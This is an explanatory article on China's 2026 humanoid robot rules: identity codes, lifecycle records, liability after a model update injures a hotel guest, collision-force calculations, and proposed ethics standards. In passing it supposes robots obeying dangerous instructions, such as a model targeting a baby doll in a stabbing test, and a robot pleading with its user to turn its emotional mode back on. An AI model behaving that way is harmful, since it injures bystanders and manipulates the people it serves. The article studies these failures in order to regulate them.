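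The *Specifications for Full Lifecycle Management of Humanoid Robots* followed in May. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) reports that the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Chinese Institute of Electronics organised the drafting. TC8 launched the platform for the identity codes in Beijing on 22 May. Chen Zishuai's *28,000 Robots Now Have "Identity Card Numbers"* (2026) reports that more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies already had a code by then.

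In mid-August, Yang Pengyue's newspaper still gave the figure of 28,000. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, most of them Chinese. Either the register had almost stopped growing or officials were repeating an old number, so it is hard to tell what share of the robots in use have a code. Some large makers are taking part, including Unitree, which has connected all its robots to the platform, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of 9 June.

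*Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (Guangming Daily, 2026) notes that only group standards, which are voluntary, exist so far, while mandatory and industry standards are in development. More than 30 leading companies and several cities have signed agreements to join, but a maker that hasn't signed can still sell a robot without a code. Xinhua's English-language article *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) overstates the standard's legal force when it describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access".

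### What goes into the record

The code has two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the product model and 17 for the individual robot. TC8 consulted more than 50 makers, and Dong Jian of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Chen Zishuai that reaching agreement was harder than the technical work. Many makers already had their own codes, so the standard lets them choose part of the content. Anyone who sees a robot on the street should be able to scan its code with a phone and see the maker, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily.

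The code never changes, so it can't include the software version. Like a car's number plate, it is useful only if someone keeps good records under that number. The table combines the duties that Chen Zishuai and Xinhua describe.

| Stage | Duty | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Give the robot a code before it leaves the factory; control quality throughout production | Maker |
| Sale | Register every humanoid sold or used in China | Not specified in the reports |
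| Use | Recall robots at once for a common defect or hazard, and update the registration | Maker |
| Repair | Get authorisation to replace a key part, link the code again and retest | Qualified service company |
| Scrapping | Erase stored data, cancel all links, dismantle the robot and never resell it | Not specified in the reports |

The standard also sets out a common technical file with each robot's main parameters. Jiang writes in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* that the guidelines apply to sellers, users and recycling companies as well as makers.

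The reports mention no entry for a software update. A service company that replaces a key part has to get permission and retest the robot, but a supplier that replaces the whole AI model apparently does not, even though the new model can change every movement. The omission is surprising because Yu Xiuming, deputy head of the standardisation institute, told Guo that responsibility for algorithm upgrades was one of the problems that prompted the standard. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes a system that logs joint wear, battery status and AI training history. If the training history included the installed software version, it would partly make up for the omission, but the Chinese reports don't mention any such logging.

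### The November draft for all robots

MIIT published draft interim measures on robot identification codes on 5 November, Yicai reported. The measures would extend the codes from humanoids to every kind of robot and require makers to follow GB/T 48541-2026, a recommended national standard. The technology site IT Home points out that this would in effect make the standard binding within the measures' scope. IT Home also reports that the standard was still out for comment. The comment period for the measures ends on 5 December.

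Under the draft, a maker must give each robot a human-readable mark, a machine-readable mark and a digital record before it leaves the factory. The maker then has 20 working days to file the code and is responsible for the accuracy of the information, according to the financial news site CFi. It can normally request codes for at most three times as many robots as it made the previous year. For robots already sold, the maker files its own serial numbers. The ethics standard, one of the mandatory standards that MIIT proposed in December, also provides for a code that cannot be altered.

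The new code has parts for the maker, the product description, the serial number and "other" information, so it is unclear how it will work with the 29-character code humanoids already have. CFi does not mention any duty to file again after a model update.

### A robot injures a guest after an update

Suppose a hotel uses a humanoid to bring things to its guests. One night, the model supplier remotely updates its vision-language-action model (VLA) from version 2.3 to 2.4. The following afternoon, the robot swings round and breaks a guest's wrist. The new model may have estimated the distance wrongly, the integrator may have raised the speed limit, or a shoulder motor may have been faulty. Investigators need different records to check each explanation.

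| What investigators need to know | Record | Likely holder | Does a Chinese standard require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which robot it was | Identity code and registration | Maker, platform | Yes, the lifecycle standard |
| Whether someone had replaced a key part | Repair record | Service company | Probably, the lifecycle standard |
| Which model version was running | Update log | Maker, model supplier | Perhaps in part, GB/T 45502 |
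| Who had changed the speed limit | Log of settings and permissions | Integrator, hotel | Perhaps in part, GB/T 45502 |
| What the guest said | Sound recording or transcript | Cloud host, model supplier | No known requirement |
| What the robot sensed and did | Camera images, joint positions, forces, commands | Maker, cloud host | No known requirement |

Both standards in the table are voluntary. GB/T 45502, for service robots, includes rules on logs, but it is a security standard, so the logs are probably more useful for finding an intruder than for reconstructing how a robot moved. TC260's proposal to audit model versions and the science ministry's ethics guidelines are not binding either. In June, Securities Times linked the identity codes to a "robot black box", which could record the missing data. No published Chinese standard seems to require one.

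The identity code shows which robot was involved, which is the easiest question in the table to answer. Local media needed no register to identify the robot that kicked the boy in Xinjiang, but they couldn't tell what program it was running or whether its sensors had detected him.

The clocks on the robot and the remote computer also have to agree, because a difference of even one second can lead investigators to match a command to the wrong image. Investigators need the old model as well as the new one. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters is about 14 gigabytes, so a supplier can easily keep a copy of every version.

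Engineers could then give both versions the guest's words and the images from just before the accident. Because a VLA assigns probabilities to possible movements, they would have to repeat the test many times. If version 2.4 starts the dangerous swing in 300 of 1,000 runs and version 2.3 in two, the update is a likely cause. The comparison works only for the first moments, because a different movement would have changed the later images.

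### Who is liable

China's Civil Code makes the producer liable for harm from a defective product, even if the producer was not careless. The injured person can claim from either the producer or the seller, and whichever pays can recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect. The hotel guest therefore doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. The guest does have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which will be difficult without the logs.

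The 2018 version of the Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger. A product is also defective if it fails to meet national or industry standards that protect health and safety. Group standards, such as the one on lifecycle management, are not national or industry standards, so a robot that fails to meet one would not automatically be defective.

The same law frees a producer from liability if it can prove the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This rule makes sense for a gear that a customer has damaged, but it works poorly for a robot whose model can be replaced after sale. The hotel's robot left the factory with version 2.3, so the maker could argue that the defect came with an update months later. A court might treat the update as part of the product. It is less clear whether a model that runs on a remote computer counts as a product. The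 Civil Code also requires producers to act when they discover a defect after sale, for example by warning users or recalling the product. This duty would matter if the maker already knew of problems with version 2.4.

The law firm Han Kun published an analysis in September 2026 of how responsibility should be divided when several companies supply one robot. It looks at who actually controls each part of the system: who chose the model, set its permissions, decided where the robot works, and can update or stop it. In the hotel case, this would mean roughly the following:

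- The body maker is responsible for the arm and its stop functions. It sold the finished robot, so the guest will probably claim from it first.
- The model supplier developed and sent version 2.4, and only it can repair the model.
- The cloud host has little responsibility if it only provides computing power, and more if it can change the version or stop the robot.
- The integrator is responsible if it raised the speed limit or removed another safeguard.
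- The hotel decides where the robot works and perhaps whether updates install automatically. The Civil Code also gives hotels a duty to protect people on their premises.
- The guest controlled only the instruction, and asking for water is not misuse.

Several companies may share the blame for an accident. They can agree by contract who will compensate whom, but Han Kun says a contract can't remove their legal liability. The firm also advises that automatic updates should never bypass approval for high-risk functions. Before the robot starts work, the companies should agree who keeps which records, for how long, and who may suspend the robot after an accident. This advice is sensible, but companies don't have to follow it.

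A company that keeps the logs has an interest in what they contain. If it made the robot, the logs could help it by showing that a customer misused the robot, or hurt it by showing that its own update was faulty. Xie Shaofeng, TC8's chairman, told Xinhua that without a real-time, trustworthy chain of data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. The duties described so far don't create that chain. To create it, a standard would have to list the records to keep, set a minimum time for keeping them and require that later changes be detectable.

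### The accident database

In August, Yin Chengxin of TC8's secretariat told Yang Pengyue that the committee would set up a way to trace accidents and build a database of them, but gave no date. By early December, TC8 did not seem to have announced who would run the database, who would have to report accidents or whether the public could read the reports.

Such a database could reveal patterns that no single investigation would find. Suppose 5,000 robots of one type are in use, half of them with version 2.4, and seven people are injured in seven cities. Each injury looks like an isolated mishap. If the reports include the model version, an analyst may notice that six of the seven robots had the update. With equally dangerous versions and equal use, six or more of the seven accidents would involve the new one with a probability of

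(7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 8/128, or one in 16.

That is a good reason to pause the update, but it doesn't prove that the update is to blame. Reports of near misses would show sooner whether the update was at fault, because near misses are more common. If the database contained only the identity code, the analyst would have to ask each maker which version had been running, and the maker might no longer know.

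### Recording inside the home

The records that would best explain an accident are also the most intrusive. A home robot's cameras may film people undressing or taking medicine, and its microphones may pick up family arguments. Han Kun warns that a supplier that promises not to store this data may still see it as it arrives. The firm adds that a customer who owns the place where a robot works doesn't automatically have the right to decide what happens to other people's personal information in the images.

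Han Kun recommends keeping no more data than necessary, but enough to reconstruct a robot's version, permissions and tool use at the time of an accident. For ordinary repairs, the device model, an error code and the time are usually enough. For accidents, a robot could store its camera images for two minutes and then overwrite them, unless it falls or hits something, or someone presses the stop button. Investigators could then see the moments before a collision without the robot keeping a permanent recording of a family's kitchen.

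This would not work for harm that appears later. If the robot hands a child a cup of cleaning fluid and the child drinks it ten minutes later, nothing triggers the recorder in time. The robot should keep a written log of its instructions, tasks and model version for longer, perhaps several months. Because a request for a particular medicine can reveal an illness, the log should stay encrypted on the robot until an accident gives someone a good reason to read it.

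The identity code poses little privacy risk as long as a scan shows only the maker, model and date. The risk grows if the register also links the code to the owner's name or the robot's location. TC8 plans standards for electronic geofencing, which would keep robots inside or outside certain areas, according to Guangming Daily. A robot can check its position against a stored boundary without sending that position to a server, and the standard could require robots in homes to work this way.

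The rule on erasing data before recycling keeps families' recordings from being sold with the scrapped robot. It also gives an owner or maker a legitimate way to destroy evidence after an injury, unless the standard suspends erasure until the investigation ends.

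## The first six national standards for humanoid robots

Even with complete records, investigators need something to compare a robot's behaviour with, such as a speed limit near people. China's first six national standards for humanoids will supply a few such figures from 1 April 2027. The State Administration for Market Regulation approved them in October 2026 under Announcement No. 43, according to Gasgoo. Five form the GB/T 48317 series on technical requirements, and the sixth covers simulation test platforms. All six are recommended standards, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026), so a maker may ignore them unless a contract, certificate or regulation requires compliance.

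### From the table to the person's hand

Beijing Daily explains the standards using the example of a robot that picks up a cup of water, walks two metres and hands it to someone who is sitting down. Before these standards, none specified how well a humanoid should perform each stage of this task or how the stages should fit together.

| Standard | Subject | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 48317, Part 1 | General rules | Common terms and a common description of the robot's systems |
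| Part 2 | Perception of the surroundings | Finding the cup and the person |
| Part 3 | Decision-making and planning | Choosing the steps and the route |
| Part 4 | Motion control | Walking steadily to the person |
| Part 5 | Manipulation | Grasping the cup and handing it over |
| Simulation platform standard | Virtual testing | Repeating the job in the same simulated room for every robot |

The national robot standards committee led the work, and robot developers wrote much of the content. According to Science and Technology Daily, the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics led the drafting of the part on motion control, and UBTECH led the part on manipulation. UBTECH's vice-president, Pang Jianxin, told the newspaper that buyers and regulators had no technical standard for accepting or supervising humanoids.

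The Beijing Municipal Government reported in April 2025 that the first projects had been approved, so the series will have taken about two years to go from project approval to standards in force. EngineAI's founder estimates that a humanoid stays competitive for one or two years at most, so many of the robots the drafters had in mind may be out of production by April 2027.

None of the six standards is mainly about safety, although CCTV News introduced them by asking how to make humanoids safe. Xinhua reports that the mandatory standards MIIT proposed on 2 December include ones for mechanical and electrical safety. Nobody has published drafts of those yet.

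### "Shall" and "should"

Chinese standards use the word *ying* (应, "shall") for a requirement and *yi* (宜, "should") for a recommendation. Even when a standard is voluntary, a maker that claims to meet it has to satisfy every "shall" but can miss a "should". Beijing Daily uses these words for some of the figures and looser language for others.

| What the standards limit | Figure | Force, as the newspaper words it |
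|---|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s | Recommended |
| Time for one whole-body movement computation | At most 20 milliseconds | "Shall" |
| Control cycle of each joint | At most 1 millisecond | "Should" |
| Updates on the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 a second | A requirement, without "shall" or "should" |
| Top stable walking speed, on flat ground with no load | At least 1 m/s | A minimum, without "shall" or "should" |
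| Success in grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% | Must reach |
| Success in grasping objects that deform or break easily | At least 85% | Must reach |
| Load the robot can move to a set place | At least 15 kg | "Should" in one passage, must reach in another |
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% | A requirement, without "shall" or "should" |

The newspaper calls 0.5 m/s a safety "red line", although it is only a recommendation. The whole standard is voluntary, and even a maker that follows it may let its robot walk faster near people. But a robot whose computer takes 25 milliseconds to process a movement fails the standard. If the newspaper's wording matches the standard's, the speed limit does the most to protect bystanders but is one of the least binding figures.

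### What 20 milliseconds covers

The timing figures apply to motion control. At 200 updates a second, the robot measures its joints and posture every 5 milliseconds, so it takes four sets of readings in the time allowed for one whole-body computation. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre, told Beijing Daily that a humanoid with fewer than 200 updates a second can barely move, or moves too awkwardly to work. Any humanoid that walks well probably meets this requirement already.

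A robot walking at 0.5 m/s covers one centimetre in 20 milliseconds, which is short enough for it to balance well. Noticing a child usually takes much longer. Many large vision-language-action models (VLAs) complete only a few cycles a second. At three cycles a second, the robot walks 17 cm between camera images, and a connection to a remote computer adds to the delay. None of the published figures limits the total time between a person coming into view and the robot starting to slow down. An integrator needs that time to calculate a separation distance by the ISO method.

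To check the 20-millisecond figure, laboratories should record the longest delay over many hours of walking, because rare freezes barely change the average. Suppose a controller normally needs 10 milliseconds but freezes for half a second once in every 100,000 computations. Its average is still almost exactly 10 milliseconds, yet it freezes about every 17 minutes, and half a second without balance control can be enough for a humanoid to fall. The national standards on test methods, which committees began drafting in August according to Securities Times, could require laboratories to record the longest delay.

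### A 60 kg humanoid walks into someone

The recommended 0.5 m/s is about half the speed at which an adult strolls. The ISO collision formula, F = v√(μk), gives a rough idea of what a collision at that speed would do. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The robot weighs 60 kg, and its whole body moves forward at 0.5 m/s as one rigid mass.
- It has no padding.
- It hits the chest of a healthy adult who is standing still and free to move back.
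- The chest has the values in ISO/TS 15066: an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 N per metre and a limit of 280 N for a brief impact.

The reduced mass is μ = 60 × 40 / (60 + 40) = 24 kg, and the force is

F = 0.5 × √(24 × 25,000) = 387 N.

That is 38% above the ISO limit. The robot would have to slow to 0.36 m/s to comply. Other cases give these results:

| Contact | Robot mass in the formula | Force at 0.5 m/s | ISO limit | Highest speed within the limit |
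|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 60 kg | 387 N | 280 N | 0.36 m/s |
| The same, counting half the robot's mass | 30 kg | 327 N | 280 N | 0.43 m/s |
| The same, with a 15 kg load | 75 kg | 404 N | 280 N | 0.35 m/s |
| Chest, with the person's back to a wall | 60 kg | 612 N | 140 N | 0.11 m/s |
| Face | 60 kg | 277 N | 65 N | 0.12 m/s |

ISO/TS 15066 counts only half the mass of the moving parts because it assumes an arm with a fixed base. A walking humanoid's whole body moves, so 60 kg is the better value, but the force exceeds the limit with either value. The last row is relevant to the newspaper's example because the person waiting for the water is sitting down, so a standing robot's hands and forearms may be level with their face.

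A heavier robot doesn't do much more harm in this model, because the person is pushed away. However heavy the robot is, the force on a free chest at 0.5 m/s can't exceed 500 N. To stay within 280 N, a robot would have to weigh less than about 18 kg, which is very light for a machine meant to carry a 15 kg load.

Padding the robot reduces the force much more than making it lighter. A soft cover as stiff as the chest halves the combined stiffness to 12,500 N per metre, which lowers the force in the first case to 274 N, just inside the limit. The cover would have to compress by about 11 millimetres, so two or three centimetres of suitable foam might be enough. A speed of 0.5 m/s is therefore defensible for a well-padded robot that bumps into a standing adult. The ISO limits are also based on the onset of pain, so exceeding them by a third would probably hurt a healthy adult without causing serious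 injury.

### What the collision formula leaves out

The largest omission is the risk of falling, since the speed limit doesn't protect a person the robot lands on. If the 60 kg robot tips over in the collision and its centre of mass drops 60 cm, the fall releases about 350 joules, nearly 50 times the robot's kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s.

The formula also treats the robot as a mass that coasts into the person, but a real humanoid's motors keep running. If the robot doesn't detect the contact and takes another step, the brief blow becomes a sustained push, for which the limit on the chest is 140 N. A fingertip or sharp edge may also exceed the ISO pressure limit even when the total force is acceptable. The limits themselves come from tests on adults.

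Beijing Daily describes 0.5 m/s as a walking pace, and a limit on walking pace alone would also fail to control how fast a robot reaches or kicks. A robot that walks at 0.5 m/s and reaches forward at the same speed moves its hand at 1 m/s. A robot that kicks while standing still has a walking speed of zero, so such a limit would not have protected the boy in the Xinjiang amusement park. Part 4 or Part 5 could limit the speed of arms and legs separately, though the newspaper mentions no such limit.

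### How near is "near"?

Under the same standards, a humanoid must be able to walk at 1 m/s or faster, which is twice the speed recommended near people. It therefore has to recognise when someone is close and slow down in time. A standard has to specify a distance for this to be testable, but the newspaper's account doesn't include one.

Suppose a robot walking at 1 m/s needs 0.3 seconds to notice a person and another 0.6 seconds to slow evenly to 0.5 m/s. The person is walking toward it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that ISO assumes. In the first 0.3 seconds, the gap between them shrinks by 2.6 × 0.3 = 0.78 m. While the robot slows, its average speed is 0.75 m/s, so the gap shrinks by another 2.35 × 0.6 = 1.41 m. The robot therefore has to detect the person at least 2.2 m away to reach 0.5 m/s before they meet. If a rule defined "near" as one metre, this robot would not have enough time to slow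 to that speed.

The speed limit also depends on a function that enforces it. The Beijing centre's Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre race for large humanoids in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 m/s and more than 20 times the recommended speed near people. A robot that can move this fast needs a speed monitor that works even when the rest of its software fails. ISO 10218 sets performance levels for such functions on industrial arms, but the public accounts of the Chinese series include no performance level for any function.

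### Nine grasps out of ten

The thresholds for grasping are easier to test, but they measure competence rather than safety. With a 90% success rate, a robot that clears 200 mugs a day may fumble 20 of them, and with an 85% rate it may fail to grasp 30 out of 200 wine glasses. Missing a glass entirely is harmless, but broken glass on a café floor can injure someone.

How much a 90% score means depends on the test conditions. The camera tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that a robot could pass in a laboratory whose tables and lights resemble its training data and then fail in most kitchens. To measure how well a robot handles unfamiliar conditions, testers would have to vary the lighting, the objects and the robot's starting position, and report the worst result as well as the average.

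The number of attempts also affects how reliable the result is. Suppose the pass threshold is 90%. A robot that succeeds at 80% of grasps on average has about a 21% chance of managing at least 18 out of 20 and passing. With 200 attempts, its chance of passing drops below one in a thousand. If the test methods allow only 20 attempts, a company whose weak robot fails can book the test again and may pass.

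The perception part should help with some of these failures. Daimon, which makes touch sensors, helped to draft it alongside Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi. Gasgoo explains that a robot needs to sense where it touches an object, how the force changes and whether the object is slipping. A robot that feels a glass slide can tighten its grip or put the glass down, but it feels the glass too late to avoid reaching for the wrong one.

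### When an instruction is unclear, impossible or dangerous

Rules on how a robot should interpret instructions would belong in Part 3, which covers decision-making and planning. Its only published threshold is 95% accuracy in both extracting and combining information. For the instruction "hand me the red cup", extracting information would presumably mean identifying the object, its colour and the recipient, and combining it would mean matching the words to what the cameras show.

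A robot that gets the information wrong in 5% of instructions and receives 60 instructions a day starts three jobs a day with wrong information. Errors can also accumulate from one step to the next. If a robot only just meets the thresholds for extraction, combination and grasping, and its errors are independent, it completes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 81% of its tasks. This figure is rough, and the result could be worse, because the laboratory might measure accuracy for each piece of information instead of each task. A robot that reads each detail correctly 95% of the time gets all the details of a five-detail instruction right in only 77% of cases.

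Neither Beijing Daily nor CCTV News describes a rule in Part 3 for instructions that are ambiguous, impossible or dangerous. The standard itself may contain one. An accuracy threshold alone would not cover any of the three cases:

- Ambiguous: a person says "hand me the cup" when there are two on the table. The robot can extract every detail in the sentence correctly and still not know which cup to take. It should ask. A VLA that outputs only movements has no way to ask, so the robot would need a separate part that detects the doubt before the arm moves.
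- Impossible: a person wants a heavy pot from a shelf that the robot can barely reach. A humanoid that keeps trying may pull the pot down or lose its balance. It should stop and explain the problem, which requires a correct idea of its own reach and strength, a weak point of the models that Jindal and colleagues tested.
- Dangerous: in the stabbing task by Sun and colleagues, a model that correctly identified the baby doll as the target would get full marks for extraction. The safe response is to refuse.

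A committee could test all three with the same equipment. It would need pairs of scenes that differ in only one detail, such as one cup or two on the table, and a record of whether the robot acts, asks or refuses. It would also have to limit how many unnecessary questions the robot may ask, because otherwise a robot could pass by asking about everything, which would make it useless in a kitchen.

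### Why the drafters adopted no international standard

China usually bases robot standards on ISO texts, but according to the public note on Part 3, there was no comparable standard abroad to adopt. This is plausible, since neither ISO/TS 15066 nor the stated scope of ISO 25785-1, the draft for balancing robots, covers how a robot decides what to do.

The explanation applies only to decisions and planning, not to the whole series. ISO (2026) published a standard on the locomotion of legged service robots, ISO 18646-5, in July, three months before China approved its six. According to ISO, it describes ways to specify and evaluate how robots with two, four or more legs move. Users choose which tests to run. The ISO methods could therefore be used to measure whether a robot reaches the Chinese minimum speed of 1 m/s.

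Beijing Daily asked E Lei why China had started so early, before anyone had settled how to build a humanoid. E Lei replied that traditional industries mass-produce first and add standards later, but the authorities wanted leading companies and research institutes to give this industry some direction from the start. The first task was to agree on interfaces and communication protocols, which E Lei compared to a universal screw hole in a car. With these in place, a company that makes hands or sensors no longer has to study every robot on the market.

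Common interfaces also make it easier to change a robot after laboratory testing, for example by fitting a stronger hand. Public accounts of the Chinese series describe no equivalent to the ISO 10218 risk assessment, which covers the whole application.

### A shared virtual test room

The simulation standard sets a common platform architecture and common test methods so that results are reproducible, according to CCTV News. Different companies can run the same scenes under the same rules and compare their scores, even if they test months apart. This could be the most useful of the six standards for safety, because simulation allows tests that would be unethical with real children. A laboratory can simulate a toddler moving into a robot's path a thousand times, varying the approach each time, and repeat the whole set after every software update.

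Whether laboratories do this depends on the scenes. The accounts of the standard describe tests of ability and don't mention dangerous instructions or people who behave unpredictably. A simulator also has to represent the harm, and the one Chang and colleagues used could do so only indirectly.

Developers train most whole-body controllers in simulation. If the simulated floor has slightly too much grip, a controller may learn a way of walking that works only on that floor. It will then pass a test on any simulation platform with the same error, but slip on a wet tile. A laboratory can reduce this risk by randomly varying friction, weight and delays in the simulation, and by repeating a sample of the tests on a real robot.

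### Which failures the six standards address

| Failure | Most relevant standard | What the public accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Perception; simulation platform | Tests of perception and repeatable scenes, with no published range of lighting or objects |
| Misread instruction | Decision-making and planning | 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information |
| Harmful instruction obeyed | Decision-making and planning | No published rule |
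| Hazard not recognised | Perception; decision-making and planning | No published rule on hazards |
| Manipulated input or model | None | No published rule |
| Changed behaviour after an update | Simulation platform | An easy way to repeat tests, but no published duty to do so |

The series deals most fully with misread instructions and unfamiliar conditions, because both make a robot worse at its job and show up in tests of ability. None of the published figures measures whether a robot can refuse a task, so a robot could meet all of them and still put a sealed can on a lit burner if told to.

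### A floor, with the technical route left open

E Lei answers doubts about the figures by saying that they set "the floor, not the ceiling". The drafters settled on them through repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users. They also avoided prescribing a technology, so that companies with different approaches could all meet the standard.

Both points have merit. Nobody knows yet whether a single large model or several smaller ones will control humanoids best, and a standard that specified a design could be obsolete before April. Setting a minimum is also the right approach to safety in principle, since the worst robot on the market is likely to hurt more people than the best one protects. A minimum of 90% for grasping at least stops makers from claiming that robots that work only in promotional videos meet the standard.

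Companies that sell humanoids helped set the standards' minimum requirements, so most of their robots can probably meet them already. The requirements are also the same for a robot that plays back stored movements and one run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model. That is fair when testing walking speed, but it means the safety tests don't cover mistakes that only a learned policy makes.

E Lei also told the newspaper that setting a safety baseline first and adding supporting standards later would give users something to rely on when they open their sites to robots. The Beijing centre envisages robots doing dirty, dangerous or dull jobs, such as calibrating thermometers and electronic scales. The present figures may be nearly sufficient for a calibration laboratory, where trained staff can keep their distance and the objects hardly change, but they are much less adequate for a shop or theme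 park.

A committee could set a minimum safety requirement without ruling out any technical approach. For example, it could require every humanoid to leave the can off the burner in all of a hundred trials that vary the wording and lighting. A company could meet that requirement with a better model, a separate checker or a robot that never goes near stoves.

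## The mandatory standards proposed in December 2026

All six of those national standards are voluntary, but MIIT has started work on mandatory ones. On 2 December 2026 it published a list of nine that it wants to develop, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. All nine are for humanoids, according to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026). One covers ethical design, and its most unusual requirement is a switch that turns off a robot's emotional mode.

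None of the nine standards is in force. MIIT's notice lists them as projects applying for approval (申请立项). The ministry is asking whether work on them should start, and people who want stricter limits have no text to comment on yet. The Standardization Administration then decides whether drafting can begin.

Each project has 18 months for development, according to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news summary. The figure is plausible because the drafters of the mandatory standard for AI agents also have 18 months. If the Administration approved the projects in January 2027, the texts would be due around July 2028, and makers would normally get a transition period after that. AiSeek also reports that China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. At that rate, makers would produce another 150,000 during the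 18 months of drafting.

### The nine projects

Stan lists the subjects of the other eight projects. Only the ethics proposal has a published description of its requirements, so the second column shows what standards on the other subjects usually cover or could cover.

| Project | Likely contents | Relevance to learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical design | Privacy, interaction with people, tracing of responsibility | Limits some kinds of behaviour |
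| Electrical safety | Shocks, overheating, battery fires, stop functions | A stop works whatever the model does |
| Mechanical safety | Crushing, sharp edges, force, stability | Reduces the harm from a bad movement |
| Chargers | Shocks and fires during charging | None |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Interference that the robot causes or has to withstand | Protects the sensors a policy depends on |
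| Cryptography | Encrypted commands, signed software | Makes manipulation harder |
| Sensitive personal data | Handling of faces, voices and health details | May limit which recordings developers can train on |
| Data recording | Records of what the robot sensed and did | Could help explain an accident |
| Whole-machine management | Perhaps registration, repair and recall | Could include updates |

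No project is specifically about autonomous behaviour, functional safety or model updates, but the drafters could cover parts of these subjects in the proposed standards. The electrical standard would be a natural place to specify how a humanoid stops, because the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines the three categories of stop. It could, for example, require the robot to kneel before the power goes off.

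The mechanical standard could do the most to prevent injuries from collisions. If it required robots to meet the ISO limit for a brief blow to the chest, the 60 kg robot in the earlier example would have to walk more slowly near people or wear a soft cover. A force limit would give makers a reason to add padding, which a speed limit alone does not. The drafters would also have to address falls.

The data-recording project could supply the records that accident investigators now lack. In the hotel case, investigators would have most of what they need if the robot had recorded its instructions, camera images, motor commands and model version. If it had recorded only battery levels and motor temperatures, they could rule out a hardware fault but not explain why the robot swung its arm.

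### The ethics proposal

The ministry wants the ethics standard to cover humanoids that work closely with people in homes, elder care, childcare and public services. It argues that current standards overlook what makes humanoids different, such as human-like interaction and simulated emotion, Stan reports. This is a fair criticism of the ISO methods, which treat a robot as a moving mass and don't assess whether a lonely person grows attached to it.

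Xinhua lists five fields: data privacy, algorithms, interaction between people and robots, social fairness, and tracing of responsibility. The published requirements cover privacy, interaction and tracing, but not yet algorithms or fairness. The algorithm field matters most for learned policies, because the drafters could use it to require that a robot refuse dangerous instructions or that its maker test each new model. The published requirements include neither rule.

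Some of the provisions need little more than a laboratory, while others depend on someone's judgement:

| Provision | How to check it | What a laboratory could measure | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of biometric data | Laboratory | Whether stored faces and voices are readable without the key | Very little |
| Deletion within time limits and on scrapping | Laboratory | Whether an engineer can recover test data | How long the limits should be |
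| Unique code that nobody can alter | Laboratory | Whether attempts to change it succeed | Very little |
| Constant notice that this is a robot | Mostly laboratory | Whether the signal stays on while the robot is running | Whether a small child would understand it |
| Switch for the emotional mode | Both | Whether one press changes speech and expressions | Which behaviour counts as emotional |
| User confirmation of intimate contact | Both | How often the robot touches a dummy without confirmation | Which contact is intimate, and who may agree to it |
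| Automatic protection in private settings | Both | How often the robot stores images in staged scenes | Which settings are private |
| Informed consent to data collection | Mostly judgement | Whether the robot asks first | Whether the person understood |
| Limit on excessive emotional companionship | Judgement | Hours of use | How much is too much |
| Ban on inducing emotional dependence | Judgement | What the robot says in scripted conversations | Whether the robot caused the dependence |

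### Testing the ethics rules

The deletion provision is the easiest to test thoroughly. Engineers can load a robot with recognisable files, wait until the time limit has passed and read the memory chips directly. They also have to check the servers, because a robot that uses a remote model sends its camera images there. But if the maker has already trained a model on a family's recordings, deleting the files doesn't change the model.

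It is unclear whether the rule on constant notice would require a robot to speak. According to Stan's account, which cites the newspaper Global Times, a robot would have to keep stating that it is a machine until someone turns it off. Xinhua's Chinese wording (持续提示) means to keep indicating or reminding, which a light or a display could also do. A robot that announced this aloud every ten minutes would do so 72 times in a 12-hour day, and its owner would soon want to mute it. The science ministry's guidelines call only for a visible marker, though they also forbid robots to imitate a human identity in ways that could mislead people, according to Xinhua.

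A switch for the emotional mode works only if the robot has a separate emotional mode. According to AiSeek, UBTECH's lifelike robots can show more than 20 emotional states. A maker can probably disable the matching facial expressions fairly easily. Speech is harder if the same language model answers questions and supplies the affectionate tone, because the switch would then have to change the model's instructions or replace the model. To test the switch, a laboratory could hold the same conversations with the mode on and off, and ask people who don't know the setting to rate the answers. It should also check that the robot doesn't plead with the user to turn the mode back on.

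The proposed requirement to confirm intimate contact comes closest to a rule on what a learned policy may do. Before moving, the robot would have to recognise that the planned contact is intimate, ask for confirmation and wait for an answer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) would need a separate component to ask, as it would for an ambiguous instruction.

This provision is difficult to apply in care work. A robot that helps someone out of bed may have to hold them around the chest several times a day. If it has to ask for confirmation every time, the person may start agreeing without listening, but asking only on the first day would be a weak safeguard. Someone who has collapsed can't confirm anything, and a young child may agree to contact without understanding it. The drafters will have to decide when a relative or carer may answer for the person and which emergencies are exempt.

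Automatic protection in private settings raises a similar problem, because the robot first has to recognise the setting. Its cameras may identify a bathroom in normal light but fail when the room is dark or full of steam. A robot helping someone bathe also can't switch off its cameras without risking a collision. A workable rule would let it use the images to move safely but forbid it to store or transmit them.

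### How much companionship is too much?

Any limit on emotional companionship needs a measure of excess, and time, the obvious measure, is a poor one. A widower might talk to a robot for three hours a day and still see his friends every week, while a child might talk to one for an hour a day and stop playing with other children. A two-hour daily limit would restrict the widower, who seems fine, but not the child.

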